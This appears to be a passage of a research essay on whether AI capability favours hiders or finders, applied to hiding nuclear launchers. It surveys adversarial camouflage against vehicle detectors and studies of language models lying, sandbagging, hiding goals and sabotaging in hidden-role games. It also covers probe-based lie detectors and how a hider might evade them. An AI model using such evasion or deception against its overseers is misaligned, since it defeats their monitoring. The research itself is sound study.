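If people could correctly identify every image that the network did, their average accuracy on all 10,000 images would be about 90 percent, close to the predicted plateau. Some of the 727 invalid images had become too vague to identify. In 39 percent of the 727, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In these, the attack had turned a picture of a horse, for example, into a reasonable picture of something else.

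These two groups of errors correspond to two kinds of camouflage. The 1,902 valid images still contained the evidence that the network missed, so a more intelligent finder could do better. In the 727 invalid images, the attack had removed or replaced most of the evidence. By the data-processing inequality, no amount of intelligence can recover that evidence from the image, so the camouflage is close to perfect.

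As both sides improve, hiders may rely less on adversarial examples that exploit flaws in the finder's software and more on ordinary camouflage, which makes a target resemble something else. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which altered images fooled people more easily if the attack had targeted a network with adversarial training. Such a network has fewer odd weaknesses, so an attack on it has to change what the picture appears to show.

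The 90 percent figure is much less general. Three people from the same laboratory are a small sample, the images are tiny, and the limit of 3 percent per color value is a convention. An attacker with no such limit could replace the whole picture and reduce accuracy to chance. The plateau therefore measures how much evidence a hider can erase from a very small image under one rule, and doesn't show how many missile launchers camouflage could hide.

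The best score on the RobustBench leaderboard rose from 44 percent for a 2018 method to 66 percent for one from 2020, 71 percent in 2023 and 73.71 percent in 2024. The 2024 result still ranks first, and the leaderboard lists no newer networks. A method called MeanSparse at first seemed to reach 75.28 percent, but an attack adapted to it lowered its score to 73.10 percent.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports a higher score after changing the final layer of the record network to compare an image with typical examples of each category. Under the same new attack procedure, accuracy on altered images rose from 74.1 to 76.4 percent. Because the procedure is new, this figure is not directly comparable with the leaderboard. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.7 to 91.9 percent. Wang argues that a classifier that responds strongly to small differences can separate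 similar objects, but also responds strongly to an attacker's small changes.

A finder with this kind of protection would make more ordinary mistakes. *VanillaBench* (2026) puts the accuracy of adversarially trained networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at 82 to 94 percent, compared with 99.44 percent for an ordinary network. This loss of accuracy is serious when real targets are rare, as in the earlier example of 100 launchers among 100,000 trucks.

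### Patterns on real objects

A hider has to put a camouflage pattern on the vehicle itself, because it cannot edit the pixels in its rival's satellite images. The pattern has to work from many directions, in changing light and against software the hider has never seen. Researchers usually design such patterns in a driving simulator and then test them on printed scale models.

Changes in viewing angle are a severe test of camouflage. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) evaluates its vehicle patterns from 1,440 views, using eight camera elevations between 0 and 60 degrees and every second degree around the car, but not from directly above. The researchers optimized the patterns against one detector and tested them on several others.

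*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports tests of camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car, photographed from different angles and distances and in different conditions. The camouflage succeeded about 73 percent of the time against convolutional networks, 71 percent against vision transformers (a newer design) and 66 percent against a third group of detectors. The similar rates suggest that a finder could not defeat the camouflage just by choosing a different kind of network. The pattern had worked better in simulation, and the researchers attribute the drop mainly to differences between simulated and real scenes. In another test, a pattern designed for an SUV remained effective on a sports car and a minibus.

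Generative models can make such patterns look more natural. Many older designs were conspicuous to people, so a human analyst could have spotted a vehicle that the software missed. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses an image editor to restyle a vehicle so that it matches its surroundings while keeping its shape. The edited vehicles also fooled detectors that the researchers had not used in designing them, but the evidence for physical vehicles is still preliminary. *VFACamou* (2026) uses a short description such as "trunk" to create clothing patterns meant to hide people from drones. The patterns reportedly make the wearer harder for people to notice too. They are designed to keep working when the viewpoint changes, which earlier patterns often failed to do.

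The share of vehicles that stay hidden can differ from the 70 percent success rate per photograph, because it depends on how many photographs are taken and from which angles. If each photograph were an independent test, a vehicle would escape detection in ten photographs in a row only about 3 percent of the time. The photographs are not independent, though, because a pattern might work from most directions and fail from a few. A satellite that always passed at a similar angle could then miss the vehicle every time, while a circling drone would soon reach an angle from which the pattern failed.

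These experiments are decent evidence that an optimized pattern can defeat current camera software when applied to physical objects. They are weaker evidence that one would hide launchers from a search, because scale models are much easier to cover, photograph and adjust than full-sized trucks, which collect mud, cast shadows and have crews climbing over them.

### Checking one sensor against another

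A printed pattern changes how a vehicle looks in visible light but does little to hide its engine heat, radar echo or weight on the road. A finder with several kinds of sensor can therefore detect a vehicle whose pattern fools the cameras. Running several camera classifiers is less useful, because the same pattern often fools all of them.

Suppose a pattern lets a launcher escape the camera classifier 70 percent of the time, while infrared and radar classifiers each miss it 20 percent of the time. Each of the three also wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary trucks. If all these errors are independent, and the finder raises an alarm only when at least two sensors agree, the results are:

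| Finder | Launchers caught | False alarms among 100,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 30% | 1,000 |
| At least two of three sensors | 74% | about 30 |

The finder catches more than twice as many launchers with far fewer false alarms. To undo this, the hider must fool the other sensors too. If a cover raised the miss rates for infrared and radar from 20 to 60 percent, the combined system would catch only about 30 percent of the launchers. Decoys with heaters and radar reflectors could bring back the false alarms by triggering two or three sensors at once.

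Disagreement between sensors is also a clue. If an infrared camera records a hot object the size of a truck where the ordinary camera's software reports bare ground, one of them is wrong. Suppose this happens with half of the patterned launchers but only one ordinary truck in 1,000. The disagreement would then multiply the odds that the object is a patterned launcher rather than an ordinary truck by 500. Camouflage that works against only one sensor could thus make a launcher easier to find than no camouflage would.

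A covering meant to defeat several sensors also involves trade-offs, because a change that helps against one may hurt against another. Thick insulation, for instance, can hide heat but adds bulk. A tunnel avoids these trade-offs and requires no knowledge of the finder's software.

### How far the benchmarks carry over

In most of the attacks on text and image classifiers, the attacker could inspect the classifier's weights, follow its gradient and learn at once whether each attempt had worked. A state hiding missiles would have to guess what software its rival uses, unless it had stolen a copy, and might get no feedback. It would therefore probably be less able to exploit flaws in a particular program than the attackers in these benchmarks were.

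In other ways, these tests restrict the hider too much. An attacker may add only ten tokens to an email or change each color value by at most 3 percent, whereas a real hider can drive away, wait for clouds, park under a roof or build a hundred decoys. A superintelligent hider would probably combine such measures and use an adversarial pattern only where it improved concealment.

Altering an image also differs from hiding a physical object. Once an attack has changed every pixel that made an image look like a horse, there is no horse left to find. A launcher under perfect camouflage paint is still there, and the finder can look for it with another sensor. The predicted plateau for image classifiers is therefore a limit on what one photograph can reveal. When the finder has several sensors, the limit depends on how much of the launcher's heat, radar echo, weight and movement the hider can also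 disguise, and at what cost.

Finally, these experiments varied computing power much more than intelligence. The attackers in Howe's study ran the same few algorithms for longer, and the defenders ran more rounds of the same training. A more capable AI could invent better methods for either side. Howe and colleagues mention existing ways to generate training attacks with less computing power, which might change the slopes in the defender's favor. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that large improvements in image classifiers will have to come from better algorithms, because relying on more computing power alone would be far too expensive. The slope below 1 is good evidence about what extra computing power does with the methods of 2025, but a single new method on either side could outweigh many doublings of computing power.

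## Whether more capable language models deceive better than they detect

Experiments with language models come closer to the symmetric question than experiments with image classifiers do, because the same model can conceal in one game and detect in the next. Both sides then have the same general ability, which researchers can raise by switching to a better model. Playing each model against itself and counting how often the hider gets caught would measure P(a, a) almost directly. Most published studies use a slightly different setup, which limits what we can conclude from them.

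### Games of hidden roles

In the video game Among Us, a few players are secretly impostors who try to kill the other players, called crewmates, without giving themselves away. The crewmates win by finishing a list of chores or by voting out all the impostors. In their paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) turned the game into text and had 18 language models play 2,054 rounds, each with two impostors and five crewmates. The prompts contained only the rules, so the impostors had to come up with their own lies.

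Every model received two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have. Its deception rating depended on its results as an impostor and its detection rating on its results as a crewmate. If I is an impostor's rating and C is the average rating of the crewmates, then

expected chance that the impostor wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − I)/400)).

After each game, the ratings move up or down according to how the result compared with this expectation.

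Newer models had higher deception ratings but not consistently higher detection ratings. Models trained to reason step by step were much better impostors than the others, but small and older models detected impostors about as well as they did. If this pattern continued, P(a, a) would fall. Suppose an old model has ratings of 1,450 for deception and 1,480 for detection, and its successor has 1,600 and 1,480. By the formula, impostors would win 46 percent of games among copies of the old model and 67 percent among copies of its successor.

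But part of the gap may come from the scoring. An impostor is one of two players on its side, while a crewmate is one of five. If a side's strength is the average of its members' skill, a model 100 points better than the rest adds 50 points to a pair of impostors but only 20 to a crew. Deception ratings would then spread two and a half times as widely as detection ratings, even if the models differed equally in both skills. That could account for much of the pattern, since the published deception ratings cover roughly twice the range of the detection ratings. This effect would also make any upward trend in detection shallower, and a shallow trend is easy to miss with 18 models.

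In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving both impostors one model and all six crewmates another. They moved the game into the three-dimensional world of Minecraft and used 12 models that can process images. Each model played every model, including itself, for a total of 1,152 matches. Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. This fits poorly with the idea that only deception improves, although a correlation cannot show which skill grows faster. Matches between copies of the same model could show this, but there were only eight per model, and a 50 percent win rate over eight matches has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

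Winning as a crewmate is also a poor measure of detection. In a separate set of 192 matches with two of the models, the crewmates won 105 times, but they won only 7 of those by voting out the impostors and the other 98 by finishing their chores. A model that wins more often as a crewmate may therefore just be better at finishing chores, and the same doubt applies to Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's detection ratings.

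The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. In one comparison, Ahn and colleagues kept the same model on both sides and changed only how the crewmates remembered events and planned. The impostors' win rate dropped from 60 to 25 percent. This drop is about as large as the gap between the best and worst impostors among the 12 models, which won 71 and 37 percent of their matches.

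In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had Llama 3.2 play every role in 1,100 games, so both sides were equally capable, but the games tested only one level of capability. Impostors won most of the games and did better when there were more of them, so which side is ahead depends largely on the rules. They usually gave vague answers instead of outright lies, and deceiving more did not reliably help them win.

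### Why detection may lag

Other games suggest that detection is the weaker skill. *WOLF* (2025) reviews two of them, The Traitors and Hoodwinked, in which models could lie but were poor at recognizing others' lies. One possible reason is that developers have not trained general-purpose models to catch liars.

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what such training could do. In Avalon, a board game, a Good majority tries to identify an Evil minority that secretly sabotages its missions. The researchers used language models to write the dialogue for most of 250 games, with assigned roles and tactics, and trained a small model (8 billion parameters) to work out who was Evil. On 25 games it had not seen, their best detector beat GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and matched Claude Opus 5.5. Those games were produced in the same way as the training games, so the detector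 may partly have learned their writers' habits. But all the trained detectors also did better than the untrained model on 20 games played by people. A state would presumably train its AI to detect deception, so the weak detection of untrained models may be a poor guide to how well a serious search would work.

Training for other purposes can also make the hider less effective. *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (Tekofsky) describes an informal contest among AI agents to sabotage a shared project without the others noticing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to sabotage the project and GPT-5.1 forgot to. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 deceived the group, each on its second try. Willingness to deceive may also change with ability. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) found that models better at reasoning misrepresented their actions more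 often in simple two-player games, but it did not test how well models detected such deception.

Some studies use another model as the judge. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of Mafia, another game of hidden roles, and measured how well the players had deceived by how accurately the model guessed who the mafia were. Because the judge stays the same, this method can compare hiders but cannot show whether better finders would keep up with them.

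### When the finder sees only text

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) studied models that concealed what they knew about a topic, such as athletes or wars. These models and honest ones wrote short stories unrelated to the topic, and a classifier had to tell from the stories which models were concealing something. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

The classifier was right more than 95 percent of the time about models retrained to conceal knowledge, because the retraining had made their writing less fluent and more repetitive. It did much worse with models instructed to conceal it. On models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, its accuracy was at most 73 percent, even after it had trained on stories from the same model. Ten graduate students who tried the task with one of these models were right 64 percent of the time, but they seldom agreed about individual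 stories.

When larger models (Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5) followed such an instruction, the classifier did no better than guessing. The original classifier had only 1 billion parameters, but versions with 8 billion and 70 billion also failed. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy declined as model size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

A likely explanation is that the stories contained little evidence of concealment. A model can hide what it knows about athletes and still write the same story about a dragon. If a larger model follows the instruction more precisely, the total variation distance between its honest and concealing stories could be close to zero, so no classifier could tell them apart. But the failed classifiers gave every story the same label, which can also happen when training goes wrong. The result is therefore good evidence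 that these classifiers fail on large models, but weaker evidence that a superintelligent reader would fail too.

People's writing can reveal just as little about whether they are lying. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for statements in German or English and to report what they really believed. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. Signs of lying used in earlier research, such as fewer first-person pronouns or less detail, had almost no correlation with deception. Detectors that had done well on other collections of lies performed close to chance on these arguments.

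Larger language models still called most of the arguments honest. Asking them to reason step by step made them too suspicious instead. Their explanations showed that they often took factual accuracy or a personal opinion as a sign of honesty, so they were relying on wrong assumptions about how people lie. A more intelligent finder might drop those assumptions, but it could still tell honest arguments from deceptive ones only if the two really differed.

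### When the finder can see inside

A finder with access to the hider's internal activity has more evidence to use. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers. Researchers can record those numbers for honest and false statements and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of statement apart.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried this on Phi-4, one of the models that played Among Us. A probe trained on unrelated examples of honesty and dishonesty reached an AUROC of 0.98 at recognizing impostors when they spoke. The probe had an advantage over the crewmates because an impostor's instructions include its secret role, which can influence the internal activity that the probe measures. Across all actions, most of which were silent ones such as moving, the AUROC was only 0.65 when the probe's input excluded the model's written reasoning.

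Probes tend to work better on larger models. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Their probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models with 7 billion or more, and exceeded 90 percent on a reasoning model of that size. One reason may be that a model has to know the truth to lie about it, so a small model that does not know the right answer may have no internal conflict for a probe to find.

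Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, extended the comparison to 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They tested four detectors: two probes, a method based on the probabilities of a model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a language model that read the hider's written reasoning. When the models were instructed to lie, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and detection accuracy of 0.41 to 0.71.

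Lies that models had learned in training were much harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues made 13 models that had a secret, such as deliberately doing badly at math, and denied it when asked. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
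|---|---|---|
| Probe on the original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detector that read the model's written reasoning still scored 0.82 on the learned lies, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

Four months later, better probes recovered much of the lost accuracy. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 examples, and the most powerful ones combined activity from many words and layers. They tested the probes on seven of the models with secrets and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. The probes were also more accurate on larger models. In tests on nine models, every probe was far less accurate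 on the smallest model in each family.

In one experiment, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal. The denial was true for one and a lie for the other, so no one could tell from the transcripts alone which model was lying. A probe of the models' internals separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

None of these hiders had trained against the probes. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) told models to make their lies look natural, but the models' internal activity still perfectly separated the lies from true answers. This is weak evidence, because the models had at most 7 billion parameters, answered only a few dozen questions, and had no way of learning what the detector measured. A hider as capable as the finder could test its own internal activity against many probes and look for ways to lie that none of them caught. It remains unclear whether detection from internal activity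 would keep improving against hiders trained to evade it. Cooney and colleagues consider such training an important next step.

### Which finder a rival state resembles

A state searching for its rival's missiles can watch vehicles and intercept radio traffic, but it normally cannot record the internal activity of the rival's planning AI. To train a probe that detects lies from that activity, it would also need to run labeled examples through a working copy of the AI. A spy or hacker might steal a copy, but the copy would not contain the launchers' locations if the rival chose them using a physical random process and stored them elsewhere. If the state got far enough into the rival's network to read the locations, it would not need the probe.

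A hider could also limit what each of its systems knows. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional company to business customers but not to users of a free service. A probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2 percent of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. A state could similarly keep the location of its missiles from any AI in contact with outsiders.

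However, detectors that cannot see inside a model sometimes do well. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether detectors could recognize AI agents that were working on a secret task. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and a language model that read only what the agents did reached 0.977. More capable models can also be better at detecting deception from text alone. Boxo and colleagues found that GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at judging deceptive arguments this way. As described earlier, detecting models also recognized AI-written text better as they improved.

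An outside finder's chances depend on whether the secret has to affect something the finder can observe. An agent on a secret task must take some action to complete it, whereas a model concealing knowledge can write an ordinary story. A missile launcher is more like the agent, because it has weight and gives off heat wherever it is. The failures of text classifiers are therefore more relevant to false radio messages and misleading statements than to the launcher.

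None of these experiments involves real heat, weight or sonar. The Minecraft games come closest to a physical search, and the models' main weakness in them was perception. Ahn and colleagues had to give the players a map of one another's last known positions, and when the impostors lost it, they killed nobody in ten games. With the map, the three best impostor models pretended to do chores about 13 times a game, and the three worst about twice. In that small comparison, behaving like a crewmate distinguished good impostors from bad ones more clearly than anything they said.

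## Who adapts last, and how many hidden objects must be found

Most experiments so far pit a hider against a finder in a single contest, with both acting at about the same time. In nuclear rivalry, by contrast, a navy may settle a submarine's design decades before anyone invents the sensor used to find it. An attacker also has to find nearly every weapon, while the hider needs only a few of them to survive. One side can therefore have an advantage even when both are equally intelligent.

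### Responding to a choice already made

In matching pennies, two equally capable players each win half the time. If one has to show its coin first, the other wins every time, and extra intelligence does not help the loser. A side that acts after seeing its opponent's choice can pick the best reply, which is called last-mover advantage.

Moving first does no harm if the choice stays secret. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Strategic hiding and exploration in networks*, study a hider who builds a computer network and places something valuable in it before an intruder arrives. The intruder can learn the layout only by exploring, because it sees only the machines it has reached and their immediate neighbors. If the hider has just enough links to connect everything, a good design is a line of machines leading from the entry point to a cluster, where the intruder has to try the remaining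 machines one at a time.

A fixed missile site can lose this kind of secrecy years after it is built, because a rival that photographed the area and recorded its radio traffic during construction can re-examine the archive whenever its AI improves. In the invented table near the start, a level-3 finder succeeds against a level-1 hider with probability 0.80 in both worlds. A site built by a level-1 hider faces that probability of being found once the finder reaches level 3, even in world B, where hiders gain when both sides improve together. The owner may also have level-3 AI by then and can use it to add decoys or a new cover, but it cannot alter old photographs of trucks carrying soil away from a tunnel.

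Stored data is less dangerous to a launcher that moves. Suppose new software finds a launcher in a year-old satellite image. If the launcher has since moved at random among 50 shelters, the finder has at most a 2 percent chance of using that image to pick the right one today. Stored images might still reveal where the shelters are, because those are fixed.

A hider can also be the side that adapts last. After learning of a new sensor, it can move its launchers within hours or change their covers within weeks, though building a new submarine hull takes years. These responses require knowing about the sensor, but a hider that moves its launchers at random times does not depend on a warning.

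### A hider that can move during the search

*Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (Surve, Bopardikar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game that can be used to measure how much a hider gains by moving a treasure after the search has begun. There are three possible hiding places, one near the finder's starting point and two farther away. The finder visits them in some order, and the hider wants it to travel as far as possible before finding a treasure. If the treasure has to stay where it is, the finder travels 3.33 units on average when both sides play optimally.

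In the new version, the hider sees the finder's first stop and may then move the treasure once to a place the finder has not visited. Moving counts against the hider as much as one unit of travel. The result depends heavily on what each side knows after that first stop.

| Situation after the first stop | Average distance, minus any moving cost |
|---|---|
| The treasure cannot move | 3.33 |
| The hider knows the rest of the finder's route | 3.65 |
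| The finder knows where the treasure was at first | 2.91 |
| Neither knows, but the finder expects a possible move | about 3.35 |

Surve and colleagues describe 3.65 as the distance against a finder that keeps to its planned route, and 2.91 as the distance against one that anticipates the move and plans again. But their calculations also give each side extra knowledge. In the calculation for 3.65, the hider chooses the best move for each complete route, although it has seen only one stop. In the calculation for 2.91, the finder's new route can depend on where the treasure started. The finder can therefore go straight to the treasure when moving it isn't worthwhile for the hider, and the distance falls further, to 2.41.

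Without either advantage, the same distances give about 3.35, so being able to move adds almost nothing in this game, and knowing the opponent's plan helps far more. Moving adds so little because the finder can randomize the order of its remaining stops, which leaves the hider with no clearly better place to go.

Knowing the finder's remaining route is more valuable to the hider when there are more hiding places. In an example with six places, it raises the average from 8.03 to 10.77 units, because the hider can move the treasure to a place the finder will reach late. The benefit shrinks as the penalty for moving rises and as the warning comes later. With three places, moving never helps the hider once the penalty reaches two units. With six, a warning after the third stop is already worthless by the cautious measure that Surve and colleagues use.

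### Contests in which both sides keep learning

The relocation game allows one response, but in a long rivalry each side can respond to the other repeatedly. Several experiments have included repeated responses.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored when no finder could see any of them, and finders scored otherwise. The hiders had the first 40 percent of each game to prepare. Both teams ran copies of the same neural network, so neither was more intelligent. Six strategies appeared one after another during training.

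| Games of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Finders chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| About 100 million | Finders use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps in place, far from the shelter |
| About 380 million | Finders climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

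The researchers had expected the contest to end when the hiders learned to lock the ramps. The seekers could ride a box only because the simulation let agents push themselves along while standing on one. According to OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, the researchers did not know that their environment supported some of these strategies. A real finder might likewise exploit a physical effect that no submarine designer had considered.

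Hiders and finders took turns adapting, but hiders needed only about 10 million games to counter the ramps, while finders needed about 270 million to get past the locked ramps. Hiders probably adapted faster because losing whenever finders used a ramp gave them immediate feedback on what to fix, which a state hiding missiles does not get.

The hiders' last countermeasure, locking the boxes, also failed to restore their position. Their average score kept falling after they learned it, which Baker and colleagues attribute to teams of one or two often running out of time to lock every box. Teams of three locked 36 percent more boxes than a single hider did.

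More capable AI can work through the same strategies much faster. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returned to the game with agents based on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. After each round of five games, the agents wrote down what they had learned for the next round. Hiders had built a shelter by round 4, and finders had used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. The gap between shelter and ramp shrank from 75 million games to about 30. Chi and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison of efficiency, because their agents already knew what ramps and walls were. The milestones also don't show which side won more often. They do suggest that superintelligent rivals could work out a response after very little practice, which would shorten the cycle for both sides.

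Animals provide a longer record of the same contest. In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) had blue jays hunt for digital moths on screens. Moths that the jays detected were less likely to reproduce, so the population evolved. The moths became both harder to see and more varied (Sridhar 2020, *Revisiting Bond and Kamil 2002*). Variety helps because predators tend to look for what they have recently caught, which gives rarer forms an advantage (*Antagonistic effects of predator color morph abundance and saliency*).

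The moths made a lasting gain as they evolved better patterns, but the jays could only learn and did not evolve better eyes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a searcher's habits give varied hiders an advantage, but it is weak evidence about what happens when both sides improve equally.

*Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) describes a simulation in which both prey and predators evolve. The 400 prey are patterned disks on photographs of backgrounds such as gravel or fallen leaves, and the 40 predators are small neural networks that guess where a disk is. At each step, three predators look at three prey. If the best guess lands on a disk, that prey dies and the other two produce a replacement. Predators keep learning from the pictures they see, and one that has succeeded in fewer than 40 percent of its last 20 attempts may starve.

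To measure progress, Reynolds tested the prey against a predator that never changed. In two runs on the same background, the camouflage improved strongly for about the first 5,000 of 12,000 steps and slowly after that. Progress also depended on the background, and was much faster on leaf litter than on pictures of yellow flowers with large patches of a single color.

This shows that prey got better in absolute terms, but not that they got better relative to the predators of their own time, which is what P(a, a) measures. Starvation also removes predators that fall too far behind, so the simulation itself pushes the sides toward balance. Reynolds suggests also testing predators against a fixed set of pictures, and acknowledges that he selected his published examples partly by hand.

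None of these contests produced a permanent winner when both sides could keep adapting. Each also continued after a loss. Prey that die leave a population behind, and hide-and-seek agents play another game, but a state that loses its whole arsenal in one night may not get another chance.

### The arithmetic of finding every weapon

Suppose a country has ten weapons and its rival locates each with probability 95 percent. If the finds are independent, the chance of locating all ten is

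0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Now suppose the rival relies on one new sensing method, which has a 95 percent chance of exposing all ten weapons and a 5 percent chance of exposing none. Each weapon is as likely to be exposed as before, but the chance of exposing all ten is now 95 percent.

| | Independent finds | One method, all or none |
|---|---|---|
| Average number located | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Chance of locating all ten | 59.9% | 95% |
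| Chance of missing exactly one | 31.5% | 0% |
| Chance of missing two or more | 8.6% | 5% |

If the chance of finding each weapon is independent of the others, a rival would need a 99.5 percent chance of finding each one to have a 95 percent chance of finding all 10. Finding every weapon is harder when the arsenal is larger. With 100 weapons, a rival that has a 95 percent chance of finding each one has a 0.6 percent chance of finding them all.

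If a method exposes every hidden weapon at once, the rival can also see whether it has worked before deciding to attack. If the rival has to find each weapon independently, it may locate nine without knowing whether a tenth exists.

How much this protects the hider depends on how many surviving weapons the attacker would accept. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one surviving submarine would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Pimpale sets a slightly lower bar for the attacker, who only has to leave too few weapons to deter the attack. If an attacker would accept one survivor out of ten, its chance of success rises from 60 to 91 percent, assuming each find is independent, and most of the hider's advantage from numbers disappears.

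Nuclear strategists disagree about how high that threshold is. Winter-Levy says most academics regard even a 90 percent success rate as nearly useless, because the remaining 10 percent of Russian or Chinese weapons would still devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed at limiting damage instead, and its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Advances in sensing cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on what a particular leader would risk.

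### Weaknesses that several weapons share

A hider that wants some weapons to survive should worry less about the average detection rate than about a single discovery that would expose everything. If a rival has a 95 percent chance of finding each of 100 weapons independently, it has about a 0.6 percent chance of finding them all. If it instead has a 10 percent chance of finding all 100 at once and otherwise finds none, the average detection rate is much lower, but the hider's chance of losing every weapon is about 17 times higher.

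Identical weapons are especially likely to share a weakness. If ten submarines have the same hull and propeller, a sensor that picks up one can probably pick up the rest when they come within range. The searcher still has to cover the ocean, so the chances of finding each submarine are partly independent, but a method that worked from orbit could find the whole fleet in a few passes.

Using different kinds of weapons helps the hider even if the added kind is easier to find. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of making a discovery that exposes all ten of the hider's submarines. The hider replaces five of them with truck-mounted launchers, which the rival has a 50 percent chance of exposing by some unrelated method. The average chance of exposure per weapon rises from 10 to 30 percent, but the chance that the rival exposes everything falls from 10 to 5 percent, because it now has to succeed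 with both methods.

The calculation assumes that the two methods are unrelated. If both forces take their routes from the same AI planner, and there is a 5 percent chance that the rival has broken into it, the chance of losing everything rises from 5 percent to almost 10. An arsenal that looks diverse, with missiles on land and at sea, can still depend on one piece of software or one communications network. Some states guard against the loss of their command network. Lalwani notes that British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

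Superintelligent AI could strengthen either side. A hider could use it to design many kinds of concealment that have little in common, and to search its own forces for links between them. But a state that relied on one AI for all of this might overlook the same weakness in every design, and a rival with similar AI might find that weakness easier to guess. The moths' variety came from random mutation and the jays' habits, with no single designer. A state could imitate that by having separate teams and different AI systems design different parts of its force.

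### Whether survival buys enough time

A state needs time to diversify its forces, and nuclear weapons may provide it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay first published on Substack, argues that a deterrent mainly lets a state postpone defeat while it develops better protection. If the rival is unsure that a first strike would work, it waits. The state uses the delay to diversify its forces, which makes the rival less sure and prolongs the delay.

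According to the essay, this works only for a state with a comparable AI industry. China could probably keep up even if the United States reached artificial general intelligence first, by using its own AI to automate production and develop new weapons. Russia has far more warheads than China but little ability to compete in AI, so the time would help it less. Smaller nuclear powers would be weaker still. The essay argues that finding and destroying weapons probably would not be enough to defeat deterrence, partly because camouflage and decoys are cheap. It treats a strike combined with missile defenses as a more serious threat.

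For equal powers, the argument is fairly reassuring, but it requires the hider to survive every stage. If a rival has a 5 percent chance each year of disarming the hider before it can adapt, the hider's chance of lasting ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Multiplying probabilities made ten independent weapons safer, but multiplying over years lowers their owner's chance of survival, because the attacker needs only one year in which it can find every weapon.

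The hider therefore has to use each delay to lower the next risk. If the yearly risk started at 5 percent and the hider's improvements halved it each year, the hider would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years. Faster progress does not automatically help. If AI made ten years of discoveries in one year, the hider would also face ten years of risk in that year unless its responses sped up as much.

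The essay illustrates the danger of rapid technological change by imagining that the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces, and Soviet leaders to attack first. In reality, each part of the technology arrived slowly enough for both sides to adjust.

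A hider is exposed from the time the finder is ready to exploit a discovery until the hider has responded. Suppose a finder needs three months after a discovery to locate its rival's launchers and plan an attack. If the hider notices the discovery after two months and takes two weeks to disperse its launchers, it is never exposed. If it notices after a year and responds just as quickly, it is exposed for nine and a half months. Noticing early can therefore matter more than responding fast, and it is hardest when the discovery is a better way to read old data.

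A strike is so quick that cutting exposure from a year to a month may not save the hider. A shorter exposure helps if it ends before a government can check the finding, plan the attack and decide to risk it. An attacker with equally capable AI could also complete some of those steps faster.

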